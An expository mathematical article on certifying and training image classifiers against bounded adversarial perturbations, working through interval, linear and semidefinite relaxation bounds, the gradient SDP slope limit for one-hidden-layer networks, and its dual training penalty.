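# Training neural networks to be certifiable by semidefinite relaxation bounds

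## Worst-case error, certificates and training against a bound

An image classifier takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks classify ordinary images well but do badly on *adversarial examples*, which are images that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change the prediction. Researchers have proposed many defences, and stronger attacks have defeated many of them. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) count seven defences from a single conference that one group's attacks defeated.

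*Certified training* is an attempt to escape this cycle. Developers compute a provable upper bound on the damage that any attack of a given kind can do, and they train the network to make this bound small. One way to compute the bound is with a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces an intractable problem about the network with a tractable one about matrices.

### The attacker and the worst case

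A proof needs a precise statement of what the attacker may do. In the standard model the attacker may change every pixel, each by at most a fixed amount $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attacker can make each pixel lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, all of them at once and each in its own direction. In symbols, the altered image $\tilde{x}$ must lie in the box

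$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\tilde{x} : |\tilde{x}_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } j\}.$$

The attacker also knows the whole network, including its weights. Most of the early experiments use this attack model on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes.

The box is an imperfect stand-in for "changes a person would not notice". Raghunathan and colleagues concede that many successful real-world attacks make changes that are plainly visible but inconspicuous. A guarantee over the box does not cover such changes. They still used the box because even this simple version of the problem was unsolved.

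Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of class $i$ and let $y$ be the true class. The *worst-case margin* of a wrong class $i$ is the largest lead over the true class that the attacker can give it:

$$m_i(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in B_\epsilon(x)} \big( f_i(\tilde{x}) - f_y(\tilde{x}) \big).$$

If this number is negative for every wrong class, no permitted change can alter the prediction, and the network is robust at $x$. The *worst-case error* is the share of test inputs at which the network is not robust, including those it misclassifies without any change.

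The maximum is hard to compute. Between its layers of weighted sums, the network applies a ReLU to each hidden unit, the function $\max(\hat{z}, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A few hundred ReLUs make the margin a jagged function of the input, with many local peaks. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that deciding whether the highest peak lies below zero is NP-complete. Nobody therefore expects an algorithm that is both exact and fast on every network.

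### Bounds from below and from above

An attack is a search for a point in the box that the network misclassifies. The strongest common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the box, takes a step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, moves any pixel that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats, usually from several starting points. The worst-case margin is a maximum over the whole box, so the margin at any point PGD finds cannot exceed it, and the error rate under attack is a lower bound on the worst-case error. When PGD fails, a better search might still succeed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a digit that a small network still classified as an eight after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 starting points at $\epsilon = 0.1$.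 Exhaustive search found a point in the same box that the network classified as a two.

A relaxation works from the other side. It enlarges the set over which the maximum runs until the problem becomes easy. The enlarged set contains everything the attacker can really do and some things that no attacker can do, so its maximum is at least as large as the true one. If even this upper bound is below zero for every wrong class, it is a *certificate*: a proof that the network is robust at $x$. The *certified error* is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies or for which there is no certificate. Hence

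$$\text{PGD error} \;\le\; \text{worst-case error} \;\le\; \text{certified error}.$$

Given enough time, a *complete* verifier returns either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every input. An *incomplete* verifier proves some inputs robust and leaves the others undecided. An undecided input may be vulnerable, or it may be robust but have a bound too loose to prove it.

The exact worst-case error, the middle term of the inequality, is known for a few networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran a complete verifier over the whole MNIST test set for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exact error was 9.74%. PGD gave 9.03%, much closer than the best earlier relaxation, which gave an upper bound of 15.41%. Attacks are not always this accurate, and they do worse as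 the box grows. For one convolutional architecture, trained separately for each box size, PGD underestimated the error by about a quarter of a percentage point at $\epsilon = 0.1$ (4.11% against an exact 4.38%) and by almost ten points at $\epsilon = 0.4$ (39.22% against 48.98%).

### Which bound to train on

Training for robustness would ideally lower the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss at any point in the box. Exact methods at the time could take hours to compute this for a single image, even for networks with a few hundred hidden units, and training would need to compute it at every gradient step. Practical methods therefore lower a substitute. *Adversarial training* uses the loss at whatever point an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training uses an upper bound.

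*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) argues that it is safer to train a network by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss than by minimising the lower bound given by an attack. The lower bound is small where the network is robust, but also where the attack happens to work badly, so minimising it draws the optimiser towards both kinds of network. An upper bound overstates the loss where it is loose, so the optimiser tends to move away from those networks.

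| Network | Loss the attack finds | True worst-case loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Minimising the first column selects B, the most vulnerable of the three networks. Minimising the last column selects A rather than C, the most robust, because the bound is loose for C. Training on an upper bound can therefore reduce performance, perhaps by a lot, but the final bound is still a guarantee, unlike the 0.5 for network B.

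Networks similar to network B have appeared in practice. The fast gradient sign method is an attack that takes one step along the gradient at the original image. Defences that trained against such approximations produced networks whose loss curved sharply around the training images. The gradient at the image then no longer showed how the loss behaved in the rest of the box, so the one-step attack failed but other attacks succeeded.

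The argument is weaker for PGD. The network with the exact error of 9.74% was adversarially trained with PGD, and the attack missed only 0.7 percentage points of that error. Minimisation had therefore moved the network only slightly, if at all, towards errors that PGD misses. The network still lacked a proof of its robustness that was quick to compute, since the relaxation gave a certified error more than five percentage points above the exact error.

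### Intervals and triangles

The quality of a certificate depends on how the relaxation enlarges the set. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that the tightest possible relaxation of a whole network would be no easier to find than the exact answer. Most methods therefore relax small pieces of the network, often one neuron at a time. They look for a *convex* set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any local maximum of a linear function over such a set is also a global maximum.

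A toy problem from the semidefinite paper of Raghunathan and colleagues can be used to compare bounds. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ and feed two hidden units, $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The quantity to bound is $z_1 + z_2$, which has a true maximum of $2\epsilon$.

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ lie in intervals with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs lie in intervals with midpoints $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. Applying a ReLU to both ends of an interval gives the bounds on its output. IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. In the toy problem, each ReLU has an input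 between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ and so an output of at most $2\epsilon$. The bound on the sum is therefore $4\epsilon$, twice the true maximum, because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ cannot both equal $2\epsilon$.

A *linear relaxation* retains more. Let $l$ and $u$ be the limits on a ReLU's input $\hat{z}$. If $l \ge 0$ the unit passes its input through unchanged, and if $u \le 0$ its output is always zero; in both cases the unit is *stable* and needs no relaxing. If $l < 0 < u$ it is *unstable*, and the relaxation replaces the bent line $z = \max(\hat{z}, 0)$ by the triangle

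$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat{z}, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat{z} - l)}{u - l}.$$

These are linear inequalities, so bounding the margin becomes a linear program. Wong and Kolter (2017) built a training method on this linear program in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. In the toy problem, the triangles give $z_1 + z_2 \le x_1 + 2\epsilon$, so the bound is $3\epsilon$.

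The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU between $l$ and $u$, so no convex relaxation that treats each ReLU as a function of only its summed input $\hat{z}$ can be tighter. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound that such relaxations allow on a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs). This bound did not significantly close the gap between faster linear bounds and PGD. Two ways past this limit are a tighter relaxation of the single neuron, as in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, and a relaxation that treats several neurons together, as semidefinite relaxations do.

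### Semidefinite programs and weak duality

A symmetric matrix $P$ is *positive semidefinite*, written $P \succeq 0$, if it has no negative eigenvalue. Equivalently, $v^\top P v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. A *semidefinite program* (SDP) optimises a linear function of some variables, subject to the constraint that a matrix affine in those variables is positive semidefinite. This constraint is nonlinear but convex, so every local optimum is global (Vandenberghe and Boyd, 1996, *Semidefinite Programming*).

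SDPs can bound expressions that involve products of variables. Suppose we want to maximise $y^\top M y$, where each entry of $y$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. This is NP-hard in general. Let $P = yy^\top$, the matrix of all products $y_i y_j$. Then $y^\top M y$ equals $\langle M, P \rangle$, the sum of the entrywise products of $M$ and $P$. The matrix $P$ is positive semidefinite, has no diagonal entry above 1, and has rank one. Only the rank condition is non-convex, and dropping it leaves an SDP whose maximum is an upper bound on the original maximum.

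For three numbers between $-1$ and $1$, the largest value of $-(y_1y_2 + y_1y_3 + y_2y_3)$ is 1, reached when two of them are $1$ and the third is $-1$. The SDP also allows the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $-\tfrac12$ everywhere else, which gives 1.5. This matrix is positive semidefinite, but no three real numbers have its off-diagonal entries as their pairwise products.

How could anyone be sure that no other matrix does better? Every maximisation problem of this kind has a *dual*, a minimisation problem in new variables. Here the dual variables are nonnegative numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$, one for each diagonal entry, and a choice of them is *feasible* if $\mathrm{diag}(c) - M \succeq 0$, where $\mathrm{diag}(c)$ is the matrix with the $c_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any feasible choice and any permitted $P$,

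$$\langle M, P \rangle = \sum_i c_i P_{ii} - \langle \mathrm{diag}(c) - M,\, P \rangle \le \sum_i c_i,$$

because $P_{ii} \le 1$ and because $\langle A, B \rangle$ is never negative when $A$ and $B$ are both positive semidefinite. In the example, setting each $c_i$ to 1 proves a bound of 3. Setting each to $\tfrac12$ proves 1.5, which settles the question.

By *weak duality*, any feasible point of the dual gives a valid bound, even if it isn't optimal. Training therefore doesn't require solving the SDP to optimality at each step. The dual variables can be optimised alongside the weights, and if the optimisation stops early, the bound is still valid but may be looser.

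### Two routes to a certificate

A bound can be sound for every network but too loose to be useful for most of them. In *Certified Defenses*, Raghunathan and colleagues found that their semidefinite bound and Wong and Kolter's linear bound each gave almost no useful guarantee on the network trained with the other, although both networks were robust to PGD attacks.

One response is to put the bound into the training loss, since training has a large effect on how easy a network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained on a linear bound had on average 121 possibly unstable ReLUs per image, and their verifier took 3.5 seconds. The adversarially trained one had 546, and the verifier took 136 seconds. Gowal and colleagues showed that even interval bounds, which are very loose on an arbitrary network,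 can become tight on a network trained against them. However, training against a bound restricts which networks training can reach, and the resulting network may be certifiable only by the method it was trained on.

The other response is to leave the network alone and find a bound that suits it. This is much more demanding, because the bound must be tight on a *verification-agnostic* network, one trained without regard to the method that will certify it. Semidefinite relaxations have been used in both approaches. The gradient SDP bound, which applies to networks with one hidden layer, puts an upper limit on how steeply the margin can change anywhere in the input space, and was designed for training. The activation SDP bound came later in the same year. It relaxes the ReLU equations of every layer for one given image, and was designed for networks that other people had already trained.

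## A semidefinite bound for networks with one hidden layer

A function with a limited slope cannot increase much over a short distance. The gradient SDP bound applies this to the lead of a wrong class's score over the true class's score. To bound this lead, Raghunathan and colleagues take its value at the original image, which one pass through the network gives, and add $\epsilon$ times an upper limit on the slope. Finding that limit takes nearly all of the work.

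Fix a wrong class $i$ and the true class $y$, and write $f(x) = f_i(x) - f_y(x)$ for the lead. A network with $d$ inputs and one layer of $k$ hidden units computes

$$f(x) = v^\top \sigma(Wx),$$

where the $k \times d$ matrix $W$ holds the first-layer weights, $\sigma$ applies the activation function to each unit, and $v_j$ is the weight from unit $j$ to class $i$ minus its weight to class $y$. Biases in the first layer move the points at which units switch on, but they do not enter the slope limit at all.

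### From a linear classifier to a path of gradients

Without a hidden layer the problem is easy. If $f(x) = w^\top x$, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The lead then rises by exactly

$$\epsilon \|w\|_1 = \epsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

Even when each weight is small, the attacker's gain adds up across the pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so weights with an average absolute value of 0.01 give $\|w\|_1 = 7.84$, and the attacker gains 0.784 at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

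In a network the gradient $\nabla f$ takes the place of $w$, but it changes from point to point. Putting the gradient at the original image into the formula gives only an estimate, the same one on which the fast gradient sign method relies. To get a true bound, Raghunathan and colleagues integrate the gradient along the straight line from $x$ to the altered image $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x + \tau(\tilde{x} - x)\big)^\top (\tilde{x} - x)\, d\tau \;\le\; f(x) + \epsilon \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|\nabla f(x')\|_1 .$$

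The equality is exact. The inequality holds because the line never leaves the box, and at each point on it the linear case limits the integrand to $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. (A ReLU has no gradient at its kink, but the argument only needs a gradient almost everywhere.)

The bound first becomes loose here, because the inequality uses the steepest slope found anywhere in the box for the whole path. For example, suppose $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and the attacker starts at $x_1 = -\epsilon/2$. The function is flat for the first half of the attacker's path and has slope 1 for the second half, so it rises by $\epsilon/2$, while the bound gives $\epsilon$.

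### Letting every unit switch freely

The steepest gradient in the box is still hard to find. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla f(x') = W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, \sigma'(Wx'),$$

so the position $x'$ matters only through the derivatives of the activation function. For a ReLU, the derivative is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Working out which combinations of on and off occur inside the box would bring back the original difficulty. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore stop asking, and replace the derivatives by a vector $s$ whose entries may take any values between 0 and 1:

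$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|\nabla f(x')\|_1 \;\le\; \max_{s \in [0,1]^k} \|W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s\|_1 \;=\; \max_{s \in [0,1]^k,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s .$$

The equality holds because $\sum_j |a_j|$ is the largest value of $\sum_j t_j a_j$ when each $t_j$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. In the resulting problem, $s$ determines which hidden units are on and $t$ determines the direction in which each pixel moves. The argument works for any activation function with derivatives between 0 and 1. A sigmoid has derivatives of at most $\tfrac14$, so the slope limit is four times smaller.

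Letting the derivatives vary freely loosens the bound in two ways. The bound treats a unit that stays off throughout the box around an image as if the attacker could turn it on. The maximum may also occur at a combination of active units that no input can produce. For example, the function $f(x) = x_1$, written as the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, has slope 1 everywhere. Its two units are never on together, but the free $s$ can turn both on, which gives a slope limit of 2.

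More units can make this error as large as one likes. With a single input, the slope of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3) - \dots$$

alternates between 0 and 1. The free $s$ can turn on only the units with a plus sign, so with $k$ units the slope limit is $k/2$.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call the result of this maximisation the *formal global Lipschitz constant*. A Lipschitz constant is the smallest valid limit on how fast a function can change, and theirs is "formal" because it treats every pattern of active units as possible. It is never below the true constant, and on at least one trained network the two were equal. For a network with 16 hidden units trained on MNIST, they tried every pattern and got a formal constant of 175.24 for the score of the digit 8. The largest gradient norm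 they measured at 200,000 random inputs was also 175.24, so some input did produce the worst pattern, and including impossible patterns did not raise the constant. Random inputs need not look like digits, though, so the slope near real images may have been much lower.

### The matrix M

The remaining problem is quadratic in $s$ and $t$. For a fixed $t$ the objective is linear in $s$, so some best $s$ has only zeros and ones, and one could in principle try all $2^k$ such vectors. Wang and colleagues checked all 65,536 patterns for 16 units in about five seconds, but the 500 units that Raghunathan and colleagues used give far too many patterns to check.

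The problem resembles MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. If each node is labelled $1$ or $-1$ according to its group, MAXCUT amounts to maximising a quadratic form over the labels. It is NP-hard, but in 1995 Goemans and Williamson showed that a semidefinite relaxation approximates it well. Raghunathan and colleagues followed their approach. Wang and colleagues later proved that the slope problem is MAXSNP-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate its maximum to arbitrary accuracy.

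The relaxation needs variables that range over $[-1,1]$, so let $r = 2s - \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The objective becomes

$$\tfrac12\, t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)(\mathbf{1} + r) \;=\; \tfrac12\, t^\top W^\top v + \tfrac12\, t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, r .$$

The first term on the right is linear in $t$. To turn it into a product of two variables, put a constant 1 in front of $t$ and $r$:

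$$u = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ t \\ r \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & v^\top W & 0 \\ W^\top v & 0 & W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v) \\ 0 & \mathrm{diag}(v)\, W & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each product appears twice in $u^\top M u$ because $M$ is symmetric, and together with the factor $\tfrac12$ this makes the objective equal to $\tfrac14 u^\top M u$. As with the three numbers in the introduction, a matrix $P$ now takes the place of $uu^\top$, without the condition that it has rank one. The slope limit is

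$$L = \tfrac14 \max_{P \succeq 0,\; \mathrm{diag}(P) \le 1} \langle M, P \rangle, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad f(\tilde{x}) \le f(x) + \epsilon L \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \in B_\epsilon(x).$$

Both the preprint and the conference version of *Certified Defenses*, by Raghunathan and colleagues, print a different $M$. They put the linear term in the wrong block, where it multiplies $r$ instead of $t$. The printed matrix corresponds to the objective $\tfrac12 (\mathbf{1} + t)^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, r$, which does not give a valid bound.

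A network with a single hidden unit shows this. Let $W = (1, -1)$ and $v = 1$, so that $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Starting from zero, the attacker raises $x_1$ by $\epsilon$ and lowers $x_2$ by $\epsilon$, which raises $f$ by $2\epsilon$. The matrix above gives $L = 2$, and so the correct bound of $2\epsilon$. In the printed form, the two weights cancel in the linear term, leaving $\tfrac12 (t_1 - t_2)\, r$. This has a maximum of 1, with or without the relaxation, so the printed form gives a bound of $\epsilon$, half of the true rise.

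This looks like an error in the written matrix. The line just before it attaches the linear term to $t$, and Wang and colleagues restate the program with the term in the right place. The paper's main experimental claim does not depend on this, because the later activation SDP bound proved a lower error for the same trained network on a random sample of test images.

### One program per pair of classes

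The matrix $M$ contains only weights, so one solution of the SDP works for every image $x$ and every box size $\epsilon$. $M$ varies only with the pair of classes, through $v$. Swapping the two classes changes the sign of $M$, and changing the sign of $t$ undoes this, so $L$ is the same in both directions. Ten digits therefore require 45 SDPs instead of 90.

For a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, $P$ has 1,285 rows. Raghunathan and colleagues needed roughly ten minutes per program with a standard solver, or around eight hours for a whole network. Certifying an image is then almost free. Let $L_{iy}$ be the slope limit for classes $i$ and $y$. The network is certifiably robust at $x$ if

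$$f_y(x) - f_i(x) > \epsilon L_{iy} \quad \text{for every wrong class } i,$$

which takes one pass through the network and nine comparisons. Dividing each lead of the true class by the corresponding $L_{iy}$ and taking the smallest result gives the box size up to which the certificate holds. The linear relaxation of Wong and Kolter, by contrast, uses separate linear programs for every image.

The bound is also loose because it does not depend on the image. One slope limit has to cover the whole input space, including regions of noise that no test image comes near. An ordinary network may be steep in such regions and fairly flat around actual digits. In their later semidefinite paper, Raghunathan and colleagues say this is why the gradient SDP bound is loose on arbitrary networks. Independence from the image is useful during training, however, because the term to be minimized depends only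 on the weights. The dual form of the SDP makes that term quick to compute.

### What the relaxation to a matrix costs

The last source of looseness is the dropped rank condition, for which there is a guarantee. The diagonal entries of $M$ are all zero, so raising the diagonal entries of $P$ to 1 does not change the objective. A positive semidefinite matrix with ones on its diagonal is a table of inner products between unit vectors. The relaxation therefore replaces each number in $u$, which we can take to be $1$ or $-1$, with a high-dimensional unit vector, and each product of two numbers with the inner product of their vectors.

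Grothendieck's inequality, a 1956 result in functional analysis, shows that this exchange increases the maximum by at most a constant factor, whatever the size of the matrix. The inequality applies when every product in the objective pairs a variable from one group with a variable from another. Here every product pairs an entry of $t$ with either the constant or an entry of $r$. Nobody knows the exact value of the constant factor, but it is below 1.783. Wang and colleagues used the inequality to prove that $L$ is always less than 1.783 times the formal Lipschitz constant. They add that if the unique games conjecture (a standard but unproved assumption in complexity theory) is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor for a closely related matrix problem.

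The measured gap can be much smaller than the guarantee allows. For the network with 16 hidden units, the SDP gave 185.18, less than 6% above the exact 175.24. For a network with 256 units, enumeration was infeasible, so the SDP's 425.04 was compared with 306.98, the largest gradient norm found by random sampling. The ratio of about 1.4 includes both the looseness of the relaxation and any amount by which sampling missed the true maximum. On the larger network, a competing method that uses linear programs for polynomial optimisation gave 1,011.65, and multiplying the matrix norms of the two layers gave 2,697.38.

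Grothendieck's constant limits only the error from this last step. It does not limit the gap between the formal constant and the true slope, which can be arbitrarily large, as the alternating sum of ReLUs showed, or the gap between the steepest slope anywhere and the slope near a particular image. If the gradient SDP bound is several times too large on some network, dropping the rank condition cannot be the main reason.

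### Spectral and Frobenius bounds

There are cheaper ways to limit the slope, and *Certified Defenses* uses two of them for comparison. The *spectral norm* $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. The farthest corner of the box lies at a straight-line distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ from $x$, so $W(\tilde{x} - x)$ has a length of at most $\epsilon \sqrt{d}\, \|W\|_2$. Applying ReLUs cannot move two vectors farther apart, and taking the inner product with $v$ multiplies a length by at most $\|v\|_2$. Hence

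$$f(\tilde{x}) \le f(x) + \epsilon \sqrt{d}\, \|W\|_2 \|v\|_2 .$$

The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It is never smaller than the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, so using it instead gives a bound that is still valid but no tighter. However, it is easy to control in training, because the usual penalty on squared weights already reduces it.

Raghunathan and colleagues found the SDP bound to be tighter than both on each of the five MNIST networks they compared. In fact the SDP bound can never exceed the spectral bound. In terms of unit vectors, write $e$ for the vector that replaces the constant 1, and $t_l$ and $r_j$ for the vectors that replace the entries of $t$ and $r$. Then

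$$L = \max \sum_{j,l} v_j W_{jl} \,\langle t_l, q_j \rangle, \qquad q_j = \tfrac12 (e + r_j).$$

Each $q_j$ has length at most 1, so the squared lengths of the vectors $v_j q_j$ add up to at most $\|v\|_2^2$. The squared lengths of the $d$ unit vectors $t_l$ add up to $d$. The sum is therefore at most $\sqrt{d}\, \|W\|_2 \|v\|_2$, by the definition of the spectral norm. The spectral bound depends on the weights only through their norms, whereas the SDP also depends on how they align with the corners of the box.

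### Two hidden units, worked through

The toy problem from the introduction is small enough to compute everything by hand. Let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad v = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

With free derivatives, the norm of the gradient is $|s_1 + s_2| + |s_1 - s_2|$, which equals twice the larger of $s_1$ and $s_2$. Its maximum is 2. The attacker starting from $x = (0,0)$ can really gain $2\epsilon$, so up to this point the derivation has lost nothing. For the SDP, the matrix is

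$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

In terms of unit vectors, the objective $\tfrac14 \langle M, P \rangle$ is

$$\tfrac12 \big( \langle t_1,\, 2e + r_1 + r_2 \rangle + \langle t_2,\, r_1 - r_2 \rangle \big).$$

The best $t_1$ and $t_2$ point in the same directions as the vectors they multiply, which leaves

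$$L = \tfrac12 \max \big( \|2e + r_1 + r_2\| + \|r_1 - r_2\| \big).$$

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ were numbers equal to $1$ or $-1$, either their sum or their difference would be zero, and the maximum would be 2. Unit vectors can be perpendicular, in which case their sum and difference both have length $\sqrt2$. If $r_1 + r_2$ also points along $e$, the objective is $\tfrac12(2 + \sqrt2 + \sqrt2) = 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$.

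No other choice gives a larger value. The first norm is at most $2 + \|r_1 + r_2\|$, and the squared lengths of $r_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 - r_2$ always add up to 4, so their lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$. At this point, the whole excess of $0.41\epsilon$ therefore comes from dropping the rank condition.

The matrix $W$ lengthens every vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the spectral bound on the rise is $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2\, \epsilon \approx 2.83\epsilon$. The Frobenius norm of $W$ is 2, so the Frobenius bound is $\sqrt2 \cdot 2 \cdot \sqrt2\, \epsilon = 4\epsilon$. In the introduction, the linear relaxation gave $3\epsilon$ and interval arithmetic gave $4\epsilon$.

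The ranking changes away from the origin. At $x = (1, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the input of each hidden unit stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Both units are on throughout the box, so $f = 2x_1$ there and the linear relaxation is exact. At $x = (-1, 0)$, both units stay off and the attacker cannot change $f$. The slope limits stay the same in both cases because they do not depend on $x$.

| Largest rise in $f$, in units of $\epsilon$ (with $\epsilon = 0.1$) | $x = (0,0)$ | $x = (1,0)$ | $x = (-1,0)$ |
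|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient SDP bound | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Spectral bound | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Interval bound propagation | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Frobenius bound | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Such differences can decide whether an image gets a certificate. Suppose the wrong class's lead is $f(x) - 2.22$, so that it trails by 0.22 at $x = (1,0)$. The attacker can raise $f$ by at most 0.2, so the network is robust there. The linear relaxation proves this, but the gradient SDP bound allows a rise of 0.241, which is more than 0.22, so it cannot certify the image.

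At the origin, the gradient SDP bound is tighter. If the wrong class trails by 0.25 there, the gradient SDP bound limits its rise to 0.241 and so certifies the image. The linear relaxation allows a rise of 0.3, so it does not. Raghunathan and colleagues also state that neither bound is always tighter. A linear relaxation works well when few ReLUs are unstable near the images to be certified. The gradient SDP bound works well when the margins are large compared with the steepest slope the weights allow anywhere, but an ordinary training loss does little to make them so.

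## Turning the bound into a training loss

To keep the slope limits small during training, Raghunathan and colleagues add them to the classification loss as a penalty:

$$\min_{W,V}\; \sum_n \ell(V, W; x_n, y_n) \;+\; \sum_{a<b} \gamma_{ab} \max_{P \succeq 0,\; \mathrm{diag}(P) \le 1} \langle M^{ab}, P \rangle .$$

Here $V$ holds the second-layer weights, $\ell$ is the classification loss on the training image $x_n$ with label $y_n$, and $M^{ab}$ is the matrix $M$ for the pair of classes $a$ and $b$. The positive numbers $\gamma_{ab}$ set the strength of the penalty. In this form, every gradient step requires solving 45 maximisation problems.

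### Why the solver cannot run inside the training loop

The gradient of the penalty depends on the matrix $P$ that attains the maximum, so a solver would have to find $P$ first. Standard solvers use interior-point methods, which solve a large system of linear equations at each iteration. These systems are generally dense and ill-conditioned, so large programs take a lot of time and memory (Liao, Ding and Zheng, 2023, *An Overview and Comparison of Spectral Bundle Methods*). For SDPs that certify whole networks after training, running time grows as the sixth power of the number of neurons and memory as the fourth (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020, *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*). The gradient SDP is simpler, but solving it for all 45 pairs still took about eight hours. At that rate, a thousand gradient steps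 would take about eleven months.

Stopping the solver early would be unsafe because a matrix $P$ that falls short of the maximum gives only a lower bound on the slope limit. Training on that bound would repeat the weakness of adversarial training.

### A valid bound from any vector

Any feasible solution to the dual problem gives a valid upper bound, even if it is not optimal. In the introduction, the bound was $\sum_i c_i$ for nonnegative numbers $c_i$, provided that $\mathrm{diag}(c) - M$ had no negative eigenvalue. This condition is hard to maintain during training because every weight update changes $M$ and may violate it. Raghunathan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty for violating it.

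Let $D = 1 + d + k$ be the number of rows of $M$, and let $c$ be any vector of $D$ real numbers. For any permitted $P$, subtract $\mathrm{diag}(c)$ from $M$ and add it back:

$$\langle M, P \rangle = \langle M - \mathrm{diag}(c),\, P \rangle + \sum_i c_i P_{ii} .$$

Each $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1, so the last sum is at most $\sum_i \max(c_i, 0)$. For the other term, write $P$ as a sum of matrices $p\, qq^\top$, where each $q$ is a unit vector and each $p$ is nonnegative. Each of these contributes at most $p$ times the largest eigenvalue of $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$, and the numbers $p$ add up to the trace of $P$, which is at most $D$. Let $\lambda_{\max}^+$ stand for the largest eigenvalue, or for zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Then

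$$\langle M, P \rangle \;\le\; D\, \lambda_{\max}^+\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_i \max(c_i, 0) .$$

A quarter of the right-hand side is a valid slope limit for every choice of $c$.

A good choice of $c$ also makes the bound as tight as the SDP. If $c$ is nonnegative and satisfies the old condition, the eigenvalue term vanishes and the old dual bound remains. If $c$ breaks the condition, adding $\lambda_{\max}^+$ to each of its $D$ entries restores it and adds exactly $D \lambda_{\max}^+$ to the old dual bound. Negative entries never help, because raising them to zero adds nothing to the bound and cannot increase the eigenvalue. The best $c$ therefore gives the same value as the old dual, which equals the maximum of the SDP.

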